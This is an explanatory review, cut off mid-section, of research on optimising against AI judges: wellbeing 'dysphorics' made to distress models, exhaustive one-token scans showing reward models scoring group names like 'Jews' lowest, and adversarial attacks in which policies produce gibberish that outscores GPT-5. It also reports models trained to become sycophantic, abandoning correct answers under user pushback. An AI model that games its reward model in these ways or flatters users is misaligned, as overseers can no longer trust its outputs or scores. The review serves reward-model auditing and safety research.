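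Unlike a rating from 1 to 10, a comparison has no lowest score, so there can always be a worse output. The published dysphoric for Llama 3.3 70B seems to reflect this. It is fluent English about being trapped in a loop of contradictory prompts and forced to cause harm while feeling boundless love for billions of conscious beings. The short paragraph uses "infinite" or "infinitely" four times, describes an existence "infinitely worse than nonexistence", and ends with a plea for the reader to stop.

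Most people would also put that situation near the bottom of any list, so the low rank isn't an obvious error. But the plea makes the rank harder to interpret, as the note under the dog joke did. A model might reject the text because of the situation it describes or because it asks for that situation to end. Repeating the comparison without the last few sentences would show how much they contribute.

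The euphorics diverge further from human priorities. The one for Qwen 2.5 72B lists sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, soft grass and good friends. In what the researchers call contrived settings, models chose the euphoric string over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter summary, *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, also mentions a preference for cosy afternoons over curing cancer. Whether that preference is a mistake depends on what the model was asked, since a person might also choose the afternoon if asked which experience feels nicer, but would choose curing cancer if asked which matters more.

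*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an independent walkthrough of the paper, reports that the image search started from random noise and ran for 500 steps. For one vision model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the score of the euphoric (high-scoring) image rose from about −2 to about +4.5 and passed that of the best natural image around step 75. People see only coloured static in the generated images, but the models describe kittens and smiling families in the euphorics, and distorted faces, blood and ants in the dysphorics (low-scoring images).

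The researchers also had models rank 30 images together with 644 text descriptions. The models ranked the dysphoric images below 99% of the descriptions, including one of an asteroid destroying the Earth. An image made for one model had little or no effect on another, so each search seems to have found a peculiarity of a single model rather than something that language models in general avoid.

### A run against a model's internal states

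*The Poison Is the Medicine* describes a hobby project that rewarded a policy for its effect on other models' internal activations, without asking those models any questions. The project compared activations for contrasting prompts, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, and used the difference as a direction. The five directions were valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal, agency, continuity of the relationship with the user, and how firmly the model stays in its role as an assistant. The score was a weighted sum of the five.

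A small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained with GRPO to write text that moved this score in three target models at once. One run used the sign +1 and another used −1, which makes the second the most literal inverted run of the cases here. The runs differed in more than sign. The first lasted 500 steps and the second 1,000, and the second also had 12 rotating starting prompts and a penalty for repetition.

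With the positive sign, the policy wrote cheerful announcements about a new job, a new baby or a yoga certificate. With the negative sign, it wrote the complaints of a frustrated user: the file isn't the right one, the solution isn't correct, you may not use any of these tools. No one had given the policy a list of emotional words. The companion page *Qwen3-4B Equanimity* compares the result to Kafka and says the texts would pass any safety filter.

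The directions may reflect how well a conversation with an assistant is going. That would help explain why these texts score so low, since a dissatisfied user is close to the worst case on that scale, even though few people would call a wrong file one of the worst things that can happen. The Llama text describes infinite agony instead, probably because its judge was different. The search that produced it had to win comparisons between described situations, which favours extreme language, while the search behind the wrong-file texts only had to produce a certain pattern of activations.

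As a check, eight models read samples of the dysphoric text and rated their wellbeing 1 out of 7, the lowest possible score. Ordinary unpleasant messages can also produce that score. Qwen3-4B gave an average of 1.4 after five of the dysphoric prompts, and 1 after being berated or after reading about domestic violence. By this measure, 1,000 steps of training produced nothing that lowered reported wellbeing more than an insult did.

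The check is also less independent than it seems, because the author set the weights of the five directions by fitting them to the Center for AI Safety's scores. The two projects' measures of what is bad would therefore tend to match even if both were wrong. The valence direction alone, without this fitting, also correlated with those scores (a rank correlation of 0.70 across categories of conversation, averaged over eight models), which is better evidence that activations and stated preferences are related.

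### Did other measures move too?

The Center for AI Safety's main argument for its score is based on measures that were not used in the optimisation, which relied only on choices between A and B. If the score were a quirk of how models answer such questions, raising or lowering it should leave the other measures roughly unchanged. If several of them change too, they may all depend on the same underlying property. Psychologists use similar reasoning, called construct validation, to test whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to.

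Other measures did change with euphoric images. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that the models' rating of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the sentiment of their open-ended answers became more positive by 0.48. Gioino (2026) writes in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that models were also less likely to end a conversation. The researchers had given them an end_conversation() function and told them they could use it at any time. In ordinary conversations, models generally used it more when the preference score was low.

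Gioino reports that, in the inverted direction, models exposed to dysphoric images wrote uniformly bleak text. One described the future in one word, "grim", and wrote a haiku about chaos and rebellion. The share of experiences that were confidently negative nearly tripled. In the test with euphoric images, that share fell from 20.7% to 3.7%. If the dysphoric test also started at 20.7%, the share would have risen to around 60%.

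Another test measured behaviour, but only for the attractive end of the scale. Models chose among four unlabelled options, each showing one kind of image: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural or dysphoric. After trying each option once, they could choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen vision models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

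Euphoric images didn't noticeably reduce the models' performance on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. This is useful because a confused model might also give odd ratings. None of the joke runs had similar checks, so the dysphorics are the strongest experiment among the inverted cases, although the quality they are meant to measure is by far the hardest to define.

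### Is the agreement evidence for the measure?

Several measures moved, so the preference score is not an isolated quirk. This doesn't show what the measures have in common.

The measures may agree because the same training shaped them all, a possibility that Gioino notes the researchers themselves raise. Developers reward models for answers that people find helpful and emotionally appropriate. A model that has learned to sound distressed at a jailbreak and pleased at thanks would probably also rank the jailbreak lower, rate its happiness lower after it and end the conversation sooner. Ren answered that models show some traits nobody is likely to have trained, such as preferring a small sum of money now to a larger one later. That example shows that training can have unplanned effects, but it has little bearing on whether the wellbeing answers are among them.

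*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, also supports the objection. It argues that training teaches models to deny being conscious, and that their reports about themselves therefore depend more on the rewards they received than on any underlying state. If training can suppress claims of consciousness, it can presumably produce them too.

A second possible explanation is the content of the input. The dysphoric text describes misery, and the models describe the dysphoric images in terms of blood and worms. Language models tend to continue in the mood of their input, so even a model with no preferences would probably write bleak poems and give low ratings after such material. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised a related doubt with Gioino, that the system may be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

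Williams covers the evidence in more detail. Across 42 models, self-reports and preference scores had an average correlation of 0.47, so in a typical model the two shared about a fifth of their variation (0.47² ≈ 0.22). The correlation was higher in larger models, which the Center for AI Safety treats as a sign that a real property is emerging. But larger models may just be more consistent in answering the way an assistant is expected to.

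The function for ending a conversation looks more convincing because it involves an action, and Williams considers it closer to a real test than anything in the other two studies. But its link with preference scores was much stronger in some models than in others. A model could also end a conversation because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate, and the same judgement could lead it to call the conversation sad. Williams adds that the researchers didn't test whether a model would act to get more of something pleasant. The experiment with four options seems to come close to such a test, although it used optimised images instead of ordinary conversations.

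The researchers also trained simple linear predictors on the activations of 12 open-weight models. These predicted preferences correctly 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the model fitted to the choices themselves, so the information is present inside the network before it answers. Showing that the network uses this information would require changing the activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. Williams cites later work by Gilg and colleagues that did this for choices between tasks. Pushing the activations of Gemma-3-27B in the right direction made it choose tasks it would otherwise have avoided, but the same method had no effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

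Changing a model's activations directly also avoids the problem of gloomy content, since the text stays the same. The results so far cast doubt on self-reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that language models do not report injected pain states. Those states may not deserve to be called pain, but if ratings fall after a sad text and stay the same after a direct change to the activations, they may be measuring the text.

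*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measurement and proposes three tests. Several measures should agree, and the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A model fine-tuned to have a different level of functional welfare should also still differ from the original when both have the same conversation history. The optimised inputs do reasonably well on the first test and partly pass the second, based on the choices among four options. The third test doesn't apply because an input changes the context, not the weights. Text that makes a model sound miserable could work the same way as an instruction to play a miserable character.

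### The case against repeating the experiment

The abstract of *AI Wellbeing* says that inverting the same method produces dysphorics, and cautions against such research "without strong community buy-in". The researchers trained some dysphoric images to help validate the measure, but they don't think anyone should scale up this work by default. Ren told Gioino that if flipping the sign of a training process creates images that seem to induce misery, people should generally avoid doing it. He said it is deeply uncertain whether models are conscious, but if they were, creating such images would be quite wrong.

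*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* suggests what more careful research could include. When AI models write code for the inverted method, the paper's auditors look for protections such as a limit that stops the search before it uses all its steps, exposure to preferred inputs afterwards, a filter for abusive content, a request for the model's consent and a review by an ethics board.

Sebo also warned Gioino that people might treat an assistant's apparent interests as stronger evidence of consciousness than they are. They might also protect the wrong thing, because what is good for the character a model plays may not be good for the system behind it.

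Better evidence that a judge's low scores are accurate is a reason to trust a judge of jokes or code, and perhaps to run the experiment again. But it is a reason to stop if the judge rates wellbeing, because the more likely a low score is to mean something like suffering, the harder it is to justify training anything to produce one.

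## What do reward models score lowest when every one-token answer is tried?

An inverted run can miss a judge's lowest-scoring outputs because the policy never samples them. Christian and colleagues avoided this problem by using a set of answers small enough to search completely. They gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used them to score every token in their vocabularies as the reply. The lowest-scoring token is the true minimum for one-token answers to that question, so it doesn't depend on the training algorithm or the penalty strength β.

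The idea of trying every one-token answer comes from a programmer who argued that people should test mathematical functions on every possible input, because there are only four billion 32-bit floating-point numbers. A language model's vocabulary is far smaller. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma models have about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji, pieces of computer code and text in many scripts. Trying every two-token answer with Gemma's vocabulary would take about 65 billion evaluations, so the exhaustive method stops at one token.

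### The lowest tokens of ten reward models

The ten models came from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with two billion parameters. All ten were based on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3.

| Reward model | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | LOVE, JOY | two strings that are ethnic slurs in English, "esclavos" (Spanish for "slaves"), "semesters" |
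| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | LOVE, JOY | "underage", "incest", "molest" |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | LOVE, LIFE | "underage", quotation marks followed by slashes, "suicidio" |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | LIFE, LOVE | "opioids", "cigarettes", "Venezuela", "Crimea" |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | LOVE, LIFE | fragments of "prostitute", bits of HTML, the Persian for "skin" and "countries" |
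| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Love, LIFE | swear words and sexual insults |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | LOVE, a marker for the end of a text | "raping", "murdering", "Hitler" |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, LOVE | ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | LOVE, Happiness | "Rape", "racism", "Republicans", "Democrats" |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | LOVE, felicity | "raping", a slur for black people, "Hitler" |

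Eight of the ten models give some form of "love" the highest score. The lowest-scoring answers vary much more, and their low scores seem to have at least three causes.

Some low-scoring tokens are bad answers because of what they mean. Asked for the greatest thing ever, a person would also rank "Murdering" near the bottom. Other tokens aren't answers at all, such as GRM-Llama3.2-3B's lowest, ".assertFalse", a software testing command that scores −11.43. A low score is reasonable here too, but it isn't evidence of what the model has learned to treat as good or bad.

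"Homosexuals" scores almost as low, at −11.31. It's no odder an answer to the question than "Tuesday" or "gravel", so something other than the question must have lowered its score. The same is true of "Venezuela", "Republicans" and "pathologist", the last of which is among the 22 lowest-scoring tokens for GRM-Gemma2-2B. Christian and colleagues suspect that names for groups of people appear unusually often in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, so the reward model learns to give responses containing them lower scores. Hate-speech detectors have a similar fault and tend to flag harmless sentences that contain "Muslim" or "mosque". Christian and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, partly because developers document their training data poorly.

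### Asking for the worst thing instead

A second question, which asks for the *worst* thing ever, helps to separate these causes. A token that scored low on the first question because it names something bad should score high on this one, while a piece of code should score low on both.

Christian and colleagues put both questions to all ten models and found that the two sets of scores are far from opposites. Many tokens score low on both questions, and a few score high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Adding a token's two scores shows how the model treats it whatever the question, and subtracting them shows how its score changes with the question. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the results are very different.

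| Ranking | Lowest tokens |
|---|---|
| Score for "greatest thing" | "raping", a slur for black people, "rape", "Hitler" |
| "Best thing" plus "worst thing" | "Jews", "Africans", "jewish", "Asians", "blacks" |
| "Best thing" minus "worst thing" | "warfare", "despair", "dreadful", "cruelty" |

The subtraction gives a list that few people would object to, so this model distinguishes good things from bad ones. The sum shows that group names score low under both questions. A low score is reasonable when the answer calls a people the worst thing ever. The low score under the positive question is harder to defend, since these are mostly ordinary names and other irrelevant nouns score higher.

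"Whites" and "Germans" also have some of the lowest sums, so the model seems to penalise naming almost any group of people, although most of the groups with such low sums are minorities. The tokens with the lowest sums differ between models, and include "homosexual", "gays" and "lesbians" in GRM-Llama3.2-3B, but punctuation, an insult and "Republicans" in ArmoRM.

Reversing a judge's score would also give different results here from asking it the opposite question. Minimising the score for the greatest thing favours slurs, code and group names as well as atrocities, while maximising the score for the worst thing favours words such as "regret" and "despair".

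Comparison with human rankings makes the low scores for group names look more clearly like an error. EloEverything is a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices, made by 12,515 users, and had the reward models score the same roughly 7,500 items as answers to a similar question. People ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591. For "Human sexual activity", the ranks were 45 and 5,913. The users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures, which the models did not. But differences in taste between website visitors and paid labellers are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 6,000 places for "Black people".

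Reward models can also score harmful text too highly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different demographic groups on controversial topics. The scores matched several groups' opinions poorly, and the models could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a particular group's view did not fix this. An inverted run would be unlikely to reveal these stereotypes, because it searches for outputs that score badly.

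### A crowded bottom

For GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the 22 highest-scoring tokens range from 3.36 to 2.16, a spread of 1.2 points, while the 22 lowest lie within 0.75 points of one another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of about 0.12 between ".assertFalse" and "homosexuals" means that a labeller would prefer the second answer 53% of the time, so being the lowest token means little. The published scores at this end also come in steps of one-sixteenth of a point, so some tokens tie because of rounding.

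All ten models have this asymmetry to some degree. Their score distributions have a long tail of high scores, with most tokens bunched lower. Among the tokens that both vocabularies share, GRM-Llama3.2-3B scores "freedom" 6.3 standard deviations above the average and the lowest token, "homosexual", 2.6 below it.

Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with AFINN-111, a word list that rates sentiment from −5 to 5. In eight of the ten models, the same increase in sentiment changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing, the change was larger among negative words on average, but significantly so in only five models.

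They suggest that the labelling question may contribute. Labellers choose the better of two responses, and people making this kind of choice pay more attention to merits than to faults. In a classic experiment, people choosing between two holidays tended to pick the one with more attractive features, but when asked which booking to cancel, they tended to cancel the same one because it also had more drawbacks. Asking labellers which response is *worse* might therefore teach a reward model finer distinctions among bad responses. Another possible reason is that the training pairs contain few awful responses, so the model has little to learn from.

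The asymmetry does little harm to a forward run, which needs fine distinctions between good answers. An inverted run relies on the lowest scores, which are the least informative. The 22 tokens that GRM-Gemma2-2B scores lowest differ by at most 0.375 points. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the ratio of the lowest token's probability to that of the highest of the 22 by about 43, compared with the reference model. But the reference model's probabilities for two such tokens can easily differ by a factor of thousands. Which bad word the policy writes would then depend more on the reference model than on the judge.

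The scores also depend on how common a word is. For the "best thing" question, more frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models. Positive words are more common in English, and when Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect remained significant in only two models. For the "worst thing" question, controlling for sentiment raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight. People show a similar tendency, called the mere-exposure effect. A judge of quality has no obvious reason to favour common words, and in an inverted run this bias becomes a small reward for rare ones, though the KL penalty works against it.

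### How much do reward models disagree?

On average, two reward models put roughly 22% of pairs of EloEverything items in opposite orders, although developers often treat models with similar benchmark results as interchangeable. This corresponds to an average Kendall's τ of 0.55, where τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Models agreed less with people than with each other. The average τ between models and people was 0.29, or about 35% of pairs in opposite orders, and the closest model reached 0.39.

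Agreement between people and models is again weakest at the bottom of the list. τ was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest, which means that people and models put about 54% of pairs in the same order. Agreement usually falls among items of similar rank, so both figures were bound to be low, but this doesn't explain why agreement was lower among the bottom 100. People ranked the Holocaust last, and most of the models placed it substantially higher.

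Models from the same developer can differ just as visibly. Of the three GRM models in the first table, two give their lowest scores to words for violent crimes and the third mostly to code. Skywork's two Gemma models have the same size and base model, but their scores have standard deviations of about 1.0 and 3.5. The same β would therefore restrain a policy much less under the model with the larger standard deviation. Under ArmoRM, whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.03, that β could keep the policy almost where it started.

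Christian and colleagues tried to predict which reward models would agree. Similarity in leaderboard rank and a shared base model together explained 80% of the variation in agreement, with rank contributing most. The 80% figure is uncertain because ten models give only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them. The base model's effect was small in this analysis but surprising, because preference training is supposed to replace a base model's leanings with those of the labellers.

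### Leanings that come from the base model

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested where this effect comes from. It used the same ten reward models but 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers used a dictionary compiled by psychologists instead of reading lists of tokens by eye. The dictionary contains words for agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "friendship").

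For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for negative questions. The effect was medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-ranked tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

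The language models underneath already had this difference before anyone turned them into reward models. To measure it, the researchers scored the change from one language model to another by the log ratio of their probabilities, as *Emulated Disalignment* had done to reverse safety training. On single tokens, though, the raw ratio picks out junk. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁹, the log ratio is 6.9, ten times that of a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

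$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The junk token now scores about 0.000000003 and the common one about 0.21. "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 shared tokens when Gemma 2 2B was the starting point and Llama 3.2 3B was the end. "Love" had the second-lowest score, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

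Lists of a judge's lowest-scoring tokens could benefit from a similar correction. A token can have the lowest score and still have no effect on training if no policy would produce it, so weighting each low score by the token's probability under the reference model would better predict the result of an inverted run.

The researchers also trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, and its gap with Llama persisted at the largest amount of data tested. Two of the GRM models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developer had used a training method designed to preserve some of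 the base model's abilities.

These experiments are strong evidence that part of a reward model's ranking comes from pretraining, but they cover words for values and don't explain the low scores of group names. For its one relevant comparison, the 2025 study added up the Gemma language models' own log probabilities for answers to the "best" and "worst" questions, and the answers with the lowest totals weren't taboo words. This is only weak evidence that the low scores come from preference training, because the bottom of a probability list consists largely of obscure fragments that nobody would write in any context.

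### From one token to many

People rarely want one-word answers from a language model, and reward models learn mostly from much longer ones. A lone token has no context to show whether "Jews" begins a sentence about history or an insult. Its score may also reflect how unusual such a short response looks. Scores for single words therefore can't be added up to predict the score of a sentence. These limits also matter for other studies that have adopted the method, such as *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which uses the same question to compare reward scores for words and tokens from African American Vernacular English and Standard American English.

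Christian and colleagues searched longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to find prompts that break a model's safety training. The method starts from a string of fixed length, uses the reward model's gradient to pick candidate replacements for individual tokens, and repeatedly swaps them in to raise or lower the score. Unlike the exhaustive search, it can get stuck, so the lowest scores it found may not be the lowest that exist.

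The lowest-scoring single token on GRM-Gemma2-2B had scored about −9.6, and the search found longer answers that scored lower. The name of a plotting package followed by "Jews", a two-token answer, scored −11.2, and a string of three code fragments scored −12.6. When the question no longer asked for one word, longer strings of brackets, function names and control tokens scored about −17. One of these searches started from a list of the model's high-scoring words, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "HOPE", and replaced all of them with text of this kind.

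Christian and colleagues later described the longer results as showing the same qualitative patterns as the single tokens. This is true of the reappearance of "Jews" under both the positive and the negative question, and of the high scores for answers that call the matter subjective. It is less true of this model's lowest scores, because its worst single tokens were mostly about violence while its worst longer strings were nearly all code. The single-token list would have been a poor guide to what a long inverted run with a weak penalty might find.

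### An audit of ordinary conversations

The opposite approach is to check a reward model on the kind of text it learned from, instead of looking for extremes. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL*, using 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic in which a person had marked one of the two responses as better. They mainly studied a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant that had already trained on these pairs, and compared it with an earlier version that had not.

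GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features, such as whether it was helpful, harmless or eloquent. The researchers then fitted a regression that estimates how many points each feature adds to the reward:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here *t*(τ) is 1 if text *t* has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, and α accounts for whatever the two conversations in pair *i* share. The coefficient β_τ is unrelated to the penalty strength β. Harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 points in the earlier model and raised it by 2.09 points after training on the pairs. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. If two responses differed only in harmlessness, the later model would favour the harmless one with a probability of 89%. If the harmful one were also more eloquent, the probability would fall to 78%.

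So the training taught the model roughly what its developers wanted. Even so, it scored the response that the person had rejected higher in 26% of pairs, compared with 43% for the earlier model. (The paper's abstract gives the 26% error rate for pairs where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the person, but the detailed results give it for the whole data set.) Training corrected the ranking in 26% of all pairs and reversed a correct ranking in another 8%.

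A reversed pair isn't necessarily the reward model's mistake. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference in 73% of the pairs, and when the researchers read some of them, they often couldn't tell the responses apart either. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. These percentages must exclude pairs where GPT-4 Turbo had no preference, since it had one in only 27% of the data. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the person wrong, but at least some of the 26% probably comes from careless or arbitrary labels.

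Rewriting the text gives clearer evidence that the errors come from the reward model. Revel and colleagues had another language model change the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, then looked only at pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred response became less cheerful and by 12% when the rejected one became more cheerful. The effect is small, but the human labels can't explain it, because only the wording changed.

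## Which mistakes of reward models does an adversarial search find?

An inverted run tests only a judge's low scores, and a forward run doesn't show which of the judge's high scores are deserved. A search for false positives therefore needs some independent sign that an output is bad. People can't rate everything a training run produces, so researchers have instead relied on a low score from a second reward model, meaningless text, or a policy that already gives bad answers.

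### A second reward model as the sign of a bad answer

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. Two reward models tend to give similar scores to text that resembles their training data, but their scores may differ widely on very different text. A large disagreement therefore suggests that a response is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The method assumes that such a response is usually also bad.

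The policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *r*₁ is the score from the target, the model under attack, and *r*₂ is the score from the second model. Bukharin and colleagues scale both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold *T* is the average score that the target gives the starting model's responses to the same prompt, and *C* is a penalty large enough that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. (The paper sets *C* to −25, and subtracting −25 would add 25 points to the responses it should punish. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, because the attacks worked.)

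The weight λ strongly affects which responses the policy learns to write. Suppose *T* is 0, and one response gets 4 from the target and 1 from the second model, while another gets 0.5 and −2. The first is probably good and the second probably bad. If λ is 1, their rewards are 3 and 2.5, so the policy learns to write the good one. If λ is 10, the rewards are −6 and 20.5, so it learns to write the bad one. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12. In a simulated task, giving the two models equal weight cut the success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

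With λ at 10, Adv-RM is close to training a model to produce the responses that the second reward model rates worst. But a response only counts if the target reward model still scores it above average, so this is a search for the target's false positives.

The simulated task also tested whether disagreement is a sign of low quality. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and two smaller reward models were trained on its choices. The correlation between the weighted disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among the starting model's ordinary responses and −0.70 among the responses that Adv-RM produced. So disagreement is a fairly good sign of low quality only when it is extreme.

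### What the attacks looked like

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three widely used reward models and found a different weakness in each. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the ten models in the one-token search, gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave unexpectedly high scores to responses without punctuation.

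An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacking response to another response but an outside evaluator preferred the other one. Four people compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced which response, and they could call a pair equal. Two large language models judged responses to 128 prompts. The last column gives the human verdict on a plain forward run with three times the usual number of steps.

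| Target | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Long forward run, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The standard errors for the human results on the Nemotron models are between 5 and 6 points, so the table doesn't show that either model is more robust than the other. Llama 405B's 24% stands out. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool language models used as judges, and a patch of gibberish in a long answer seems easy to overlook. Success was also harder because a language model had to choose the same response in both orders. Someone who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that the 70B model was mostly safe from this attack.

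All these figures mean "worse than another response", which is a weaker claim than "bad". A response without punctuation can still answer the question.

Attacks involving Skywork's model transferred weakly between targets, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. The searches therefore mostly found quirks of individual models, like the optimised images in the wellbeing experiments.

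### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a false positive if the second model makes the same mistake. Reward models often learn from similar data, so shared mistakes may be common. Sycophancy is a likely example. People who compare responses sometimes prefer the one that agrees with them, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn that preference.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how sycophantic Llama-3.1-8B became after training with different reward models. The test measures whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. The sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% before reinforcement learning to 67.6% after ordinary PPO. Training the reward model with Adv-RM lowered the final rate to 47.6%, which removed about 60% of the increase. Retraining the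 reward model on the results of a different search that doesn't depend on a second reward model lowered the final rate to 43.1%, which removed about 73% of the increase.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data. This explanation fits the numbers, but the effect of those biases is hard to separate from that of other differences between the searches, and they were comparing a rival method with their own. Both kinds of retraining also reduced helpfulness, from 79.2 after ordinary PPO to 72.8 with Adv-RM and 70.4 with the other search.

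### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, avoided the need for a second reward model by scrambling everything the policy wrote. Language models handle text as token numbers, and each family of models has its own numbering. Training software normally turns the policy's tokens into text, which the reward model's tokeniser then splits into its own tokens, so the words stay the same. Zhang and colleagues instead passed the token numbers from Qwen3-8B directly to a reward model based on Llama 3.1. Those numbers stand for different tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so a fluent English sentence becomes a jumble. In a second version, they scrambled the tokens with a fixed random permutation of the vocabulary.

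The policy trained with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with the reward model's score as its only feedback. The scrambling never changes, so the policy can learn which of its own tokens turn into high-scoring ones. Every sample is nonsense from the first step, so the policy doesn't have to find nonsense by chance. A KL penalty wouldn't make the result readable, because it compares the policy's tokens with the reference model's before the policy's tokens are scrambled.

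The attacks targeted two of Skywork's second-generation reward models. The Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the benchmark used for the one-token search. The table gives average scores on 100 test prompts, with eight responses per prompt for the trained attacks.

| Response | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
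| Trained nonsense, mismatched numbering | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Trained nonsense, random permutation | 43.78 | 14.81 |

With the permutation, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based reward model. In the other three cases, 93% to 98% did. Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the policy produced repeated bits of code such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. This scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 13-point lead means that a labeller would prefer GPT-5's story about once in half a million comparisons.

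The random tokens score far below GPT-5's outputs, so the reward models don't overrate nonsense in general. The Llama-based reward model gave the text scrambled by the permutation an average score of −18.15 before training and 43.78 at the end, although the text was nonsense throughout.

The same judge therefore scores some gibberish near the bottom of its scale and other gibberish above anything GPT-5 writes. This limits what an inverted run can show. If a run with a weak penalty ended in gibberish at −18, it would seem to show that the judge can detect gibberish, but it would not reveal the gibberish that scores 43.

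Zhang and colleagues also truncated the responses for the Llama-based model, using the mismatched numbering. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and pieces of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. The score then jumped from about 7 to over 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. They conclude that the effect depends on length. But truncating a response also changes how it ends, and training only scored whole responses, so the last few tokens may matter more than the length. Adding the original ending to a shorter piece would separate the effect of the ending from that of length.

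The method worked on both reward models, but each attack required training a new policy. Nobody reports scoring the nonsense made for one model with the other, so we don't know whether a particular string would fool both. Zhang and colleagues leave defences to future work and suggest retraining on the examples. A simpler defence would be to reject text before scoring if an ordinary language model gives it a tiny probability. This would probably catch most of the nonsense, since any such model would rate it as very unlikely.

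### Steering good answers down and bad answers up

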